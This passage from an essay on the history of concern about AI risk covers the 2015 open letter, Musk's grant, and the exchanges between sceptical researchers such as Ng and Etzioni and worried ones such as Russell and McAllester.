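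This probably made it easier to sign. Someone who worried about biased software or unreliable cars could agree with every word and still think that the risk of extinction was zero, so the signatures don't show agreement with Hawking. They do show a change since the AAAI panel of 2009, which had wanted to reassure the public. Deep learning had progressed rapidly in the meantime. Bostrom welcomed the attention, but he told Khatchadourian he feared that concern about nearer problems would "swallow up" concern about the long term.

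After the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the gift would have covered both budgets for about five years.

### "They are not AI researchers"

Critics had the obvious objection that Hawking, Musk and Gates did not work on AI. Joy had admitted that when he designed software and microprocessors, he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work on it.

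Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said that AI was "eons away".

In Ng's comparison, Mars could become overcrowded one day, but nobody lives there yet, and people would have plenty of warning. Bostrom doubted that they would have as much warning with AI. Researchers might work for decades to bring AI to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and find that a genius was only a small step further on. Russell pointed out that companies were already spending billions of dollars on the breakthroughs that AI needed, while nobody was doing anything comparable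 to fill Mars with people.

Russell also told a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading expert on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting power from it as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can underestimate what is about to happen in his own field, but not that experts usually err in this direction. Others have expected progress too soon. The scientists who proposed the first AI research project in 1955 hoped for a significant advance in a single summer, and the nanotechnology Yudkowsky expected never arrived.

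The sceptics' timing was poor, though. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that no machine would be able to describe the content of an image for at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs, although Poggio replied that it did not understand what it saw. Etzioni said in 2015 that nobody responsible expected "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. Well before the ten years were over, people were using AI to write essays and computer programs. These mistakes weaken the argument that the danger was too distant to think about, but they don't show how dangerous AI is.

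Some researchers had never shared the sceptics' confidence. David McAllester, who led the AAAI panel's group on long-term questions, told Khatchadourian that he would be uncomfortable saying he was 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. In effect, he was unwilling to put the risk below 1% for that period. His remark was cautious, but it was more informative about the size of the danger than anything Hawking, Musk or Gates said.

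In May 2015, Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex a list of AI researchers who had expressed concern about AI, including McAllester, Russell, Legg, Schmidhuber, Sutton and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. He was answering critics who had once said that only cranks on the internet feared AI. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, the critics said instead that no real expert did.

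Alexander's list shows that some experts were worried, but not how many, because he chose people for their views. They also did not all fear the same thing. Moravec, for instance, expected robots to replace humans and did not much mind. The 8% average from Müller and Bostrom's most cited group is better evidence of what leading researchers typically thought, despite the group's low response rate.

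Alexander also quoted several sceptics and found that they largely agreed with the worried researchers. Both groups thought that nobody should panic or ban AI research. The worried researchers thought that a few able people should start work on the problem, and the sceptics thought that such work might be useful.
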